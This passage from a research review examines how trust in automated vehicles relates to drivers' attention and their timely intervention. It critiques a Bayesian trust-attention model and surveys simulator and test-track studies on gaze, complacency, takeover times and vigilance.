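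To check whether the arithmetic had raised workload, the researchers gave participants the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. They added up the scores for every question except the one about physical demand. The totals were weak evidence that the manipulation worked. The Bayes factor was 1.915, which means the scores were 1.915 times as likely if workload differed between the groups as if it did not. Someone who had considered the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now give a 66 percent probability to a difference.

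The odds were about 6 to 1 that the medium-paced group felt a higher workload than the group with no task. The odds were below 1 when the fast-paced group was compared with either of the other groups, so there was little sign that it felt a higher workload than they did.

The effect of "workload" on attention is hard to interpret because only the groups with arithmetic had a second screen to read. Even very easy sums would have drawn their eyes away from the drive, so the result may show that people look at a second screen when there is something on it, whether or not they are under mental strain. A secondary task that participants heard instead of read would help separate the effect of mental strain from the effect of the screen.

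### How well the model fits

Bodala and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to find plausible values for the model's parameters. This method draws thousands of combinations of values. The more probable a combination is, given the data and the researchers' prior assumptions, the more often the method draws it. They then used the fitted model to generate predictions and compared them with what participants did.

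| What the model predicted | Measure of fit | Learning phase | Interaction phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings | Correlation | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Eye tracking | Correlation | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Perceived events | AUC | 0.71 | – |
| Takeovers | AUC | – | 0.67 |

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions and the data rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations for gaze are extremely high, but they are weaker evidence for the model than they might seem. Bodala and colleagues describe no test on people or events left out of the fitting, so the model was reproducing data it had already used. Differences between people may also account for much of the fit. If one participant watches the drive 90 percent of the time and another 40 percent, a model that learns only each person's average will produce a high correlation, even if it cannot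 predict when either of them will look away.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model separates events at which a participant took over from events at which a participant did not. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen takeover event a higher chance of takeover than a randomly chosen event without one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

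Suppose a model predicts takeover probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for three events with a takeover, and 0.5 and 0.2 for two events without one. Pairing each event in the first group with each in the second gives six pairs. The model ranks the takeover event higher in every pair except 0.3 against 0.5, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, halving them all would leave it unchanged, even though the predicted number of takeovers would also halve.

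An AUC of 0.67 means that the model ranked the positive case above the negative one in about two-thirds of pairs. Bodala and colleagues conclude that the model describes the data well. That seems generous for takeovers, where the fit was weakest and mistakes matter most on the road.

Some of this modest success may come from the type of event, which the model also takes into account, rather than from trust or attention. If crossing cyclists and cars waiting at a junction were equally common, and people took over for 70 percent of the cyclists and 30 percent of the cars, a model using only the type of event would have an AUC of 0.70. The researchers don't report a comparison with a model that leaves out trust and attention, which would be needed to show how much they add.

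### Does trust lower attention in this experiment?

The researchers assessed the two hypotheses about attention using 95 percent credible intervals. If the model and the prior are right, each interval has a 95 percent probability of containing its coefficient. The interval for the effect of trust on attention excluded zero, as did the intervals for medium and high workload. The results held when the researchers tried different priors.

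Within the model, there is good evidence that the trust coefficient is negative. Its practical importance is harder to judge because Bodala and colleagues plot the intervals but do not convert them into a quantity such as the change in time spent watching the road for each ten points of trust.

It is also unclear whether trust caused the change in attention. The researchers assigned people to workload groups at random, but they measured trust without manipulating it. A relaxed person might give high trust ratings and also watch the road less, without one causing the other.

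Attention could also affect trust, because a participant absorbed in her arithmetic may miss the vehicle's mistakes and so go on trusting it. The equation partly addresses this by relating trust after one event to attention at the next, while accounting for the person's previous attention. How well this works depends on how well attention is measured, and a participant can look at the right screen while still thinking about arithmetic.

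A steady decline in attention over the session is a more serious possibility. If everyone's attention drops by 0.05 per event because the drive is boring, while everyone's trust stays at 0.50, a trust coefficient of −0.1 fits the data perfectly even though trust has no effect on attention. The printed equation has no term for the passage of time, so an effect of boredom can be mistaken for an effect of trust. The risk is smaller if the scale of latent trust is centred on zero, because attention would then have to change in opposite directions for people with low and high trust. Adding a separate time trend to the equation would be a simple check.

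Bodala and colleagues asked people to rate their trust, which avoids one form of circular reasoning. When gaze serves as the measure of trust, as in some studies that Kohn and colleagues review, trust and attention are linked by definition. The two are still not fully separate in the model, which infers trust from all of the data together, so gaze can affect its trust estimates. The ratings came from a single question. The researchers also collected answers to a longer, validated trust questionnaire but left the analysis for later.

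### Does attention affect the decision to intervene?

Bodala and colleagues state in their abstract that trust affects attention, which in turn affects the decision to intervene. They provide much less evidence for the second effect than for the first. None of their three hypotheses directly concerns the second effect, and they report no coefficient or credible interval for the effect of attention on takeovers or for the direct effect of trust on takeovers.

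The researchers built both effects into the model before fitting it. A model can fit reasonably well even if one of its links contributes nothing. For example, the coefficient for attention might be close to zero, and the model might predict takeovers from trust and the type of event alone.

The design of the experiment makes this link hard to test. The secondary task differed between groups only in the learning phase, when nobody could intervene. In the interaction phase, when participants could intervene, they all did the same arithmetic. The experiment therefore did not randomize how distracted people were when they had to decide. Any difference between the original groups in the interaction phase would have to be an after-effect of the learning phase.

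The learning phase could have shown whether distraction makes people miss critical events, since the groups differed in distraction and participants reported the events they noticed. Bodala and colleagues give only the AUC of 0.71 for these reports, not the number of events each group missed. A follow-up could vary the arithmetic during the interaction phase and compare takeovers between groups, counting needed and unneeded takeovers separately.

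### What came after the report

The paper doesn't seem to have led to a longer version. The CV of Soh, the senior researcher, includes publications up to 2023 but lists only the three-page report for this study. The laboratory's page about the study links to the paper but not to data or code. Without the data or the remaining equations, other researchers cannot easily check whether the minus sign is a misprint or whether accounting for a time trend would remove the effect of trust.

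Other modellers have not clearly taken up the combination of trust and attention either. In 2025 Jeevanandam and Jain compared seven earlier models that connect a person's mental states to reliance on automation. All seven include trust, and some add workload, perceived risk or self-confidence, but none includes attention. The comparison leaves out the model by Bodala and colleagues. Jeevanandam and Jain recorded eye movements in their own experiment but did not analyse them in that paper.

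Experimenters have continued to study these links without using the model. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, also reports that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* tracked trust, monitoring and responses to a failure over repeated drives.

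## Does trusting a vehicle more make people watch it less?

In the experiment by Bodala and colleagues, people who trusted the vehicle more paid less attention to it, but the researchers did not try to change anyone's trust. Most other studies of trust and gaze have the same limitation. In these studies, people who trust the vehicle more generally look more at their phones, tablets and videos, but the results are less consistent on whether they look less at the road.

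### Comparing people with more and less trust

In 2016 Hergeth and colleagues put 35 people in a simulated self-driving car and gave them a visually demanding secondary task. Participants who reported more trust checked on the automation less often. Checking also decreased as trust increased over the session. Personality is a weaker explanation for this second result, since a relaxed temperament might make someone both trusting and inattentive but would not change much within an hour.

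Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, also found that people who trusted the vehicle more watched the road less and the secondary task more. These people also had lower electrodermal activity, which is the skin's electrical response to sweating and increases when people are tense, so they seem to have been calmer.

Small samples leave the strength of such relationships very uncertain. If a study of 35 people finds a correlation of −0.4, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.65, a strong relationship, to −0.08, almost none. Some recent studies are even smaller. *Trust and Visual Focus in Automated Vehicles* (Singh, Ziat and colleagues, 2025) compared beginners with experienced drivers in a sample of 20. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles* describes an experiment with 13 people, a sample so small that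 the interval around a correlation of −0.4 would include zero.

Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, compared groups that differed more in trust. They sent a trust questionnaire to 90 people and invited the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting to a simulator. Participants rode along a motorway at 130 km/h for about half an hour and could read, use their phones or play games on a tablet. The distrustful group watched the road 43.4 percent of the time and the trustful group 28.3 percent. Group membership accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in watching time that the other factors in the analysis did not explain.

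The two groups looked at the driving environment about equally often, so the trustful group's looks must have been shorter. Hergeth and colleagues, by contrast, found a difference in how often people looked. The length of each look matters for safety because a driver who looks up often but briefly may see a cyclist without having time to work out where the cyclist is going.

Comparing the two extremes makes trust look more important than it would among ordinary drivers, most of whom fall in between. The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 14 of the 20 distrustful participants and 6 of the 20 trustful ones. Nobody could take over from the car, which the researchers had described as a Level 4 vehicle that needs no human fallback. Since watching the road couldn't help them prevent a crash, the distrustful group may have watched because they were nervous or curious.

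In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) gave 48 participants a reason to watch the simulated road by having them brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared beside it. Meanwhile, a tablet on the steering wheel played either variety shows or news. The researchers split participants into two equal groups by trust score. The high-trust group spent more time looking at the videos, and trust accounted for about 12 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in viewing time.

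The result for the road ahead was much weaker. Over the whole half hour, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.117). In the first ten minutes, the high-trust group looked at the road 27 percent less. Zhang and colleagues call this difference significant, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.060). The type of video had a clearer effect than trust on how long people watched the road, accounting for 15 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation, compared with about 6 percent for trust.

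*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* offers even less support, although the researchers conclude in the discussion section that people with more trust monitor less. After a drive in a simulated Level 3 car, 34 people rated their trust once, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers tested whether this rating predicted how long, how often and how soon people had looked at the road environment, the central mirror, the speedometer and a tablet, with separate tests for automated driving, manual driving and the transitions between them.

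Trust had no significant effect on how people looked at the road environment in any mode. During automated driving, people with more trust spent somewhat more time looking at the road environment, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.148). Across all areas and modes, 8 of the 78 effects of trust tested were significant, when about 4 would be expected by chance. Seven of the 8 involved the tablet. In the other, people with more trust took longer to first look at the central mirror.

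The tablet results are hard to read as neglect, because the tablet was the car's own display. It showed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so a careful supervisor would have good reason to look at it. The relationship was also curved. If z is how many standard deviations a person's trust is above average, the predicted difference in viewing time during automated driving, in the units of the analysis, is

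0.02z + 0.18z²

This gives 0.20 for someone whose trust is one standard deviation above average and 0.16 for someone one standard deviation below. Wary people therefore looked at the display almost as much as trusting people, and both looked at it more than people with average trust.

Trust may have made so little difference in this study because participants had no secondary task, and those who felt free to look away from the road had little else to look at. The same team's conference paper, *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, probably describes the same 34 people, so it should not count as separate evidence.

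Research outside driving suggests that the kind of trust matters too. One meta-analysis combined three experiments in which people monitored an automated system, and it separated trust in how well the system performs, trust in how it works, and trust in the purpose for which its designers built it. People who trusted the system's performance more looked at it less, but the other two kinds of trust showed no such relationship. This makes sense if people look to catch failures. A driver may admire the engineers who built her car and understand how its cameras work, yet still watch it closely because it brakes late. A single question about trust, like the one Bodala and colleagues used, mixes these attitudes and may hide part of the relationship.

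### Changing trust and measuring gaze

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect by changing people's trust and then measuring where they look. But it is hard to change trust without also giving people another reason to look at the road or away from it.

One way to test this is to vary how well the car drives. Wang (2018), in *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, assigned people to a simulated vehicle that drove either perfectly or poorly. People trusted the perfect vehicle more, and those who reported more trust monitored less. But bad driving attracts attention regardless of trust. Even a passenger who trusts the car completely is likely to look up if it swerves towards the kerb.

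Petersen and colleagues used spoken warnings instead. Each of their 30 participants completed three drives of about ten minutes, during which the car approached stopped vehicles. In one drive it gave no warning. In another, it announced each stopped vehicle five seconds before reaching it. In the third, it also told the driver whether to take control.

| | No warning | Announcement | Announcement and advice |
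|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18.0% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Switches of gaze per second | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Petersen and colleagues found significant effects on trust and on the share of time people spent looking at the road, but not on how often they switched their gaze between the road and the task. The drop from 18 to 12 percent would be 36 fewer seconds looking at the road in a ten-minute drive.

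Trust probably did not cause this whole drop. The announcement raised trust by 2.8 points and reduced looking by 6 percentage points, or about 2.1 percentage points for each point of trust. At that rate, a driver whose trust was 8 or 9 points above the no-warning average would never look at the road. A simpler explanation is that a driver who knows the car will announce every stopped vehicle has less need to search for them, even if she thinks no better of its driving.

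Körber, Baseler and Bengler avoided this problem in 2018 by changing only what people learned about the car before the drive. Their 40 participants received information designed either to promote or to lower trust, then took the same 17-minute motorway drive in a simulated Level 3 car. The information produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. The group given the trust-promoting information looked less at the road and instruments and more at the secondary task.

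When drivers had to take over to avoid an obstacle, the trust-promoted group did so an average of 1.15 seconds later than the other group. Six of its members hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. Some of the six may have seen the obstacle too late because they were looking at the task, and others may have seen it in time but waited for the car to deal with it. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

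This is the best evidence that trust reduces monitoring, because both groups faced the same traffic in the same car. But people may have treated the information as an instruction. A driver who reads about a car's limitations may conclude that the researchers want her to watch the road, and do so even if her trust hasn't changed. Researchers could test this by telling both groups the same thing about how important it is to watch the road, but giving each group a different figure for how often the car fails.

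### Using gaze to measure trust

Many of these researchers instead wanted to measure trust continuously without interrupting the drive, and hoped to do so by tracking gaze. Hergeth and colleagues concluded that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other kinds of behaviour. Walker and colleagues found that gaze and electrodermal activity together predicted people's trust ratings better than either did alone.

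Comparing gaze with a separate trust rating is a reasonable way to see whether the two are related. But if a later study uses gaze as its measure of trust, its results cannot be evidence that trust affects gaze, because the study would find the two related whether or not they are.

*Trust in automation before and after the experience of take over* reports a simulator study in which 72 people aged 19 to 79 filled in trust questionnaires before and after the drive. The researchers also recorded gaze, using changes in how people scanned the road to measure changes in trust. The questionnaires can show whether trust changed, but because the gaze data were used to measure trust, they can't also show that a change in trust altered people's scanning. Petersen and colleagues likewise treated time spent looking at the road as a measure of trusting behaviour, so they counted the drop from 18 to 12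 percent as an increase in trust.

Gaze alone can be a misleading measure of trust. Zhang and colleagues found that the type of video affected how long people looked at the road, so a researcher who relied only on gaze would have to conclude that a more entertaining programme makes people trust their cars more. The suburban driver's measured trust would likewise rise each time her phone buzzed.

A questionnaire can also make the reasoning circular. One of the nine statements in Manchon and colleagues' trust scale was about being able to focus confidently on other activities instead of monitoring the driving environment. People who intended to look away would agree with it and so get a higher trust score. The other eight statements covered topics such as safety and handing over the driving in bad weather, so this probably explains only part of the difference between the groups. Repeating the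 analysis without that statement would show how much of the difference it explains.

Kohn and colleagues recommend distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from behaviour, which in the model they use also depends on how much risk a person perceives in the situation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it. The average correlation was quite low. Dependence is a different behaviour from gaze, but the result is a reason not to use any single behaviour as a substitute for asking people how much they trust the automation.

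### How watching affects trust

Even when researchers measure trust and gaze separately, gaze may influence trust rather than the reverse, because a driver can learn from the car's mistakes only if she notices them.

A driver who watches her car less can end up trusting it more, even if trust has no effect on where she looks. Suppose two drivers have cars that mishandle one in ten critical events. The first driver watches every event. The second looks at her phone so much that she notices only three in ten of the mistakes, and she assumes that everything else went well. If each driver's trust settles at the share of events that seemed to go well, it will be 0.90 for the first driver and 0.97 for the second.

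People who watch more end up trusting the car more if it makes no mistakes and they learn only from what they see. Suppose two drivers each begin with one good and one bad experience, and their trust is the share of their experiences that were good. The first watches the car handle eight events, so her trust rises to 9/10. The second sees only two, so her trust rises to 3/4.

The effect of watching on trust can therefore exaggerate or hide the effect of trust on watching, depending on how reliable the car is and what people assume about the moments they miss. The simulated cars in these experiments often drive well, so watching them may raise trust and partly hide any drop in watching that trust causes. This could contribute to weak results such as those for the road environment in the 34-person study. That study is especially open to the problem because participants rated their trust only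 once, at the end, when everything they had seen could affect the rating.

In real driving, trust and attention may influence each other. A driver who trusts her car looks at her phone more and notices fewer of the car's mistakes, so her trust stays high and she keeps looking at her phone. Another driver with the same car, who happened to see it fail in the first week, watches more closely and notices more mistakes. After a few months, their opinions of the car could differ greatly.

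Changes over time also do not show whether trust reduces monitoring or reduced monitoring raises trust. Manchon and colleagues found that trust rose in both groups while the number of glances at the driving environment fell by 28 percent, but they acknowledge that people may have become used to the simulator. In a laboratory experiment with 75 people, trust in the performance of a warning system that was only 70 percent reliable increased over three sessions, while visual checks of the task it supported became less frequent. Growing trust may have led people to check less, but checking less may also have raised trust by hiding some of the system's errors. Attention to a monitoring task also tends to decline with time anyway.

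The critical events in Manchon and colleagues' study provide slightly better evidence. The car braked hard for roadworks in one event and for a slow truck in the other. Right after these events, people looked at the driving environment more than they did later. Trust also fell slightly, so the timing fits the idea that lower trust makes people watch more. But a warning sound came before each event, and sudden braking is startling, so attention might have increased without any change in trust.

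To separate the two directions, an experiment would have to change trust and attention independently. Researchers could randomly assign each participant a high or low figure for the car's failure rate, and randomly assign when each person looks at the road, for example by making the secondary task available only at certain times. They could then test whether the failure figure affects where people look when they are free to look anywhere, and whether the viewing schedule affects how much they trust the car. Some cars in the experiment would have to make mistakes and others not, because watching should lower trust in a car that makes mistakes and raise it in one that doesn't.

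Repeated measurements would also help, because researchers could test whether a person looks at the road less than usual during a stretch of driving when her trust was higher than usual beforehand. Comparing her with herself removes stable differences between people, such as temperament. Researchers would have to measure trust before collecting the gaze data, and account for how much she was already looking at the road and how long she has been driving.

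Such an experiment would need more people than most existing ones. If the true effect were half as large as the difference between Manchon and colleagues' two groups, researchers would need about 130 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

### Is it complacent to watch a reliable car less?

Researchers disagree about whether watching a vehicle less because you trust it is a failure or a sensible use of attention. The disagreement began with laboratory studies of complacency, which means watching automation too little. In the 1990s Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to steer and manage fuel in a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engine gauges. People missed many more of the automation's failures when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied.

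Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them continuously, and should look least at those that rarely go wrong. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure because they are looking elsewhere. To call someone complacent, researchers have to work out how often that person should have looked and show that they looked less.

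For example, if a driver's best schedule is to look up every five seconds, she will catch only about a quarter (1.3/5) of the failures that leave her 1.3 seconds to act, as the failure involving the cyclist did. A researcher who saw only that she missed three failures in four might call her complacent, even though she was following her best schedule.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey accepted in a 2010 review that complacency has to be judged against a standard, but still treated it as a problem of attention. In their account, people who have several tasks shift attention from the automated one to those they must do by hand. This affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not cure it. A person may also look straight at a gauge and fail to take in what it shows.

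The results from driving fit either view. Petersen and colleagues' participants looked at the road less when the car warned them of stopped vehicles. This was a sensible way to score more points on the search task, even if it may seem complacent, because the warnings were reliable and came about two and a half seconds before a driver would start to lose points for being too close. Körber and colleagues' trust-promoted group is harder to judge. Six of them crashed, but they had been given information that encouraged them to trust the car, which was a Level 3 vehicle designed to let the driver look away.

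A third possibility is that people divide their attention sensibly but start from a mistaken belief. If a driver thinks her car fails once a year when it really fails once a week, she may look as often as her belief justifies and still look far too little. Her attention is working properly, and the problem is overtrust. The three explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | If the driver learns that failures have become more likely | If the secondary task becomes more demanding | If she is looking at the road when the car fails |
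|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible economy | She looks more, as often as the new risk justifies | She looks less only if each glance now costs her more | She usually notices |
| Failure of attention | She still looks less than the risk justifies | She looks much less, even when the stakes are high | She may not notice |
| Overtrust | She corrects her belief and then looks as often as she should | She looks less only if each glance now costs her more | She usually notices |

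To test these predictions, researchers would have to set the failure rate, the time available to respond and the penalty for missing a failure, then calculate how often each participant should look. They would also need to ask participants how likely they think a failure is. A driver is overtrusting if she looks often enough for the risk she believes in but too little for the true risk. If she looks too little even by her own estimate, her problem is attention, and better information about the car's reliability would not be enough to fix it. None of the driving studies described here compared people's gaze with such a calculated standard.

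The calculation also depends on whose interests it includes. In a simulator, the best strategy is the one that earns the most points. On a real street, a driver might weigh the pleasure of reading a message against the risk to herself and decide that glancing at the road every five seconds is enough, but the cyclist also faces much of the danger and gets nothing from the message. At Level 2 the driver must supervise continually, so five seconds on the phone would break the rules even if it were the best choice for her.

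## When does watching the road lead to a timely intervention?

A driver who is reading a message when a critical event begins will probably take over later than one who is already watching the road, and experiments support this. In most of these experiments, though, a takeover request alerts the driver, whereas a supervisor often has to notice the problem without an alert.

### Taking over on request

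Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. People took longer on average to take over when they were using a handheld device or doing a visual secondary task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when they could hear or feel the request to take over. Age made no consistent difference.

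A secondary task that occupies the eyes and hands delays drivers' responses modestly on average. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, cite an earlier analysis of 93 studies in which people with such a task took an average of 3.12 seconds to respond, compared with 2.54 seconds for people with no task. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 8 metres in the extra 0.58 seconds.

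The slowest drivers matter more than the average because collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that takeover times vary more when the average is longer. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and the standard deviation is always 40 percent of the average. If everyone has six seconds to take over, a secondary task that makes the average 23 percent longer raises the number of late takeovers from about 8 in 1,000 to 29 in 1,000, nearly four times as many.

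Takeover time usually runs from the request until the person steers, brakes or presses a button, so it doesn't measure how well they drive afterwards. A slow takeover can be a careful one. Liang (2025) notes in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that people with more time available generally take over later and perform better.

A driver can take over quickly before knowing what is happening on the road. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) studied this on public roads in Gothenburg in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*. Their 30 participants, all Volvo employees, rode in a car that seemed to drive itself, but a researcher was driving it with hidden controls in the back seat. Participants could bring a phone or a magazine. Each automated stretch lasted four to six minutes and ended with a tone and a message on the instrument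 display. Participants then had six seconds to switch off the automation by pressing two buttons.

When the request came, 37 percent of participants' gaze was on the road. One second later, only 8 percent was, because most people looked down at the instrument display. Gaze on the road took about 15 seconds after the request to return to its level in manual driving. At the road's speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h, a car covers roughly 300 metres in that time. Practice made no significant difference over the four requests. The study measured gaze, not responses to hazards, so we don't know whether these drivers would have missed a hazard. Part of the dip came from the design of this request, which gave people a message to read and a countdown to watch.

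Mental demand can slow a takeover too. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues gave 42 people 21 takeover requests each in a simulated Level 3 car, with tasks such as counting backwards aloud. Higher workload went with longer takeover times. Higher trust went with better control of the car after the takeover, which seems to contradict Körber and colleagues' experiment, where only people in the trust-promoted group crashed. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after each takeover, so a smooth takeover may have raised their ratings, even though the researchers asked them to rate only the period beforehand.

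The study's most telling result for supervision, mentioned only in passing, is that none of its nearly 900 takeovers was an intervention. Participants had been told to take over when prompted or whenever they felt it was necessary, and the drives included accidents and fog, but everyone waited for the request. Waiting was reasonable because the request came ten seconds ahead.

### Failures without a warning

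A silent failure is one that the car neither detects nor announces. Louw and colleagues exposed 30 people to 12 silent failures each on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. The automation switched itself off while participants had their hands off the wheel, and the only clues were a change in the dashboard display and a tiny sideways movement of the car. In one drive, participants read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen.

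Everyone eventually took over after every failure, but they took longer on average with the arrows (2.18 seconds) than without them (1.49 seconds). The paper's text assigns the longer time to the drive without arrows, apparently by mistake. The car strayed into a neighbouring lane 50 times, 35 of them in the drive with the arrows. Taking over sooner did not always mean better control. People responded almost a second faster on curves than on straight roads, but 32 of the 50 times the car strayed were on curves, where it left its lane more quickly.

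These times are probably shorter than they would be on a real road. The researchers had told participants that the automation would fail, and it did so every minute or two. Responses also sped up with practice, from 2.21 seconds on average at the first failure to 1.57 at the third. Participants also had little to judge, because someone has to steer once the automation is off. The suburban driver's car is still steering and keeping its speed when it fails to respond to the cyclist, so its movement gives no sign that it has failed. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of malfunctioning automation, concludes that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to spot a hazard by comparing what the car does with what it should do.

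In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, however, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) found that the time participants had spent looking away affected neither how many imminent hazards they detected nor how fast they responded. Participants did visual tasks of various lengths, then saw a road scene and pressed a button if it contained a hazard. Whether a driver is looking away when a hazard appears may therefore matter more than how long she has been looking away. But participants didn't have to predict what the car would do about the hazard.

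Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, distinguished more directly between seeing a hazard and acting on it. In a simulator, 48 people travelled along city streets at 30 mph, sometimes driving by hand and sometimes supervising a Level 2 car with their hands off the wheel. The car made no takeover requests, and the researchers told participants that it could not detect or respond to hazards. The hazards were a pedestrian entering the car's path from the left, a pedestrian entering from the right, and an oncoming car turning across the road.

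People looked at these hazards about equally early in both modes, but they braked or steered later when they were supervising.

| Hazard | First action when driving by hand | First action when supervising | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

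At 30 mph, a car travels between 9 and 14 metres during these delays. Late detection is unlikely to explain them. Seeing a hazard sooner also did not reliably lead people to act sooner. In daylight, people looked at the pedestrian from the left almost half a second earlier than after dark (a borderline result), but they did not act significantly earlier.

Participants may have been slower to intervene because caution takes more effort in an automated car. A person driving by hand can touch the brake when a pedestrian approaches the kerb and carry on if he stops. A supervisor who touches the brake cancels the automation, and these participants had been told to keep it on as much as possible. They were also less likely to react to pedestrians who stopped short of the road. Moving a hand or foot back to the controls may have added to the delay. An expectation that the car would prevent a crash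 is a less likely explanation, since the researchers had told participants it wouldn't and hazards came about once a minute.

### Drivers who looked and did not act

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found a more serious gap between watching the road and intervening. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then swerved around a stationary object, leaving participants about three seconds before they reached it. The object, either a balloon made to look like a car or a full garbage bag, had been visible from a curve 14 seconds before impact.

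For the first 30 participants, who received only brief instructions, the car braked by itself about a second after the swerve. Only one had started to steer by then. Eleven had looked away from the car's path or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at some point in the drive, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

For the other 76 participants, the car did not brake. The researchers gave them more information and reminded them to watch the road whenever they looked away.

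| Preparation and reminders | People | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training on the car's limits, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| The same training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

In total, 21 people crashed (28 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 19 to 39 percent), although the training had stated explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, but with 30 people in a group, only a very large benefit from holding the wheel would have been detectable.

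Victor and colleagues report that the drivers who crashed had their eyes on the object, but their detailed results show that some had glanced away shortly before. All five people who crashed in the first group kept their eyes on the car's path for the last five seconds. Among the 60 people who had training, however, 6 of the 16 who crashed glanced away during those seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who avoided the object. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred experiments, so looking away was still related to crashing. The other 15 drivers who crashed, 20 percent of the 76 drivers, had not looked away in the last five seconds.

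The researchers think these people saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. One driver recalled almost starting to steer, then leaving it to the car. Of the 16 who crashed after the training, 11 said they had realized too late that they needed to act. On average, people who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for people who didn't crash.

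Victor and colleagues link this to a theory from *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to keep its errors small. A driver who predicts that the car will brake sees nothing wrong with an object ahead. Her prediction fails only when the car doesn't brake, and by then she has little time. At 70 km/h, a driver had to start braking hard within about 1.6 seconds of the swerve to stop before the object. If she gave the car one second to react, she had about 0.6 seconds left to start braking, though she might still have been able to steer around the object.

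This is the direct effect of trust on intervention in Bodala and colleagues' model. The evidence for it is suggestive, but participants gave their ratings and explanations after the event, so what they did may have influenced their answers. Someone who has just swerved around a bag may conclude that she never trusted the car, and someone who hit it may say she trusted the car to explain why she did nothing.

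Some drivers may have looked at the object without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed it until the vehicle in front swerved, although it had been in view earlier and their eyes were on the path. Missing the early view would have given them 11 seconds less warning, but it does not explain why they failed to act once the object was in plain sight, when most drivers avoided it.

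The test conditions may also have encouraged people not to intervene. Two researchers rode in the car, one as a backup safety driver, and some participants said that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. A driver might also choose to run over a garbage bag. The researchers did not test a group driving manually, which would have been the most useful comparison to add. If 10 percent of that group had hit the same objects, automation would account for about 18 of the 28 percentage points.

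Expectation is still the best single explanation for the drivers who kept their eyes on the path, because it fits both what they said and the large difference in trust. It fits Lee and colleagues' results less well, because their participants delayed intervening even though the car never handled a hazard. There is probably more than one reason why supervisors who see a hazard fail to act in time.

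### Watching for a long time

Even a supervisor who distrusts her car and tries to watch it may get worse at noticing hazards over time. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s in research on radar operators. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off.

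In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants monitored the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, with no other task. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful.

A follow-up by the same team, described in Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), used a similar procedure with 60 drivers. Their car drove through fog past junctions where other cars were waiting. About 1 in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and the drivers had to press a button when they saw one that did. They detected fewer after the first ten minutes. They also did worse when the waiting cars came more often or appeared unpredictably on either side of the road.

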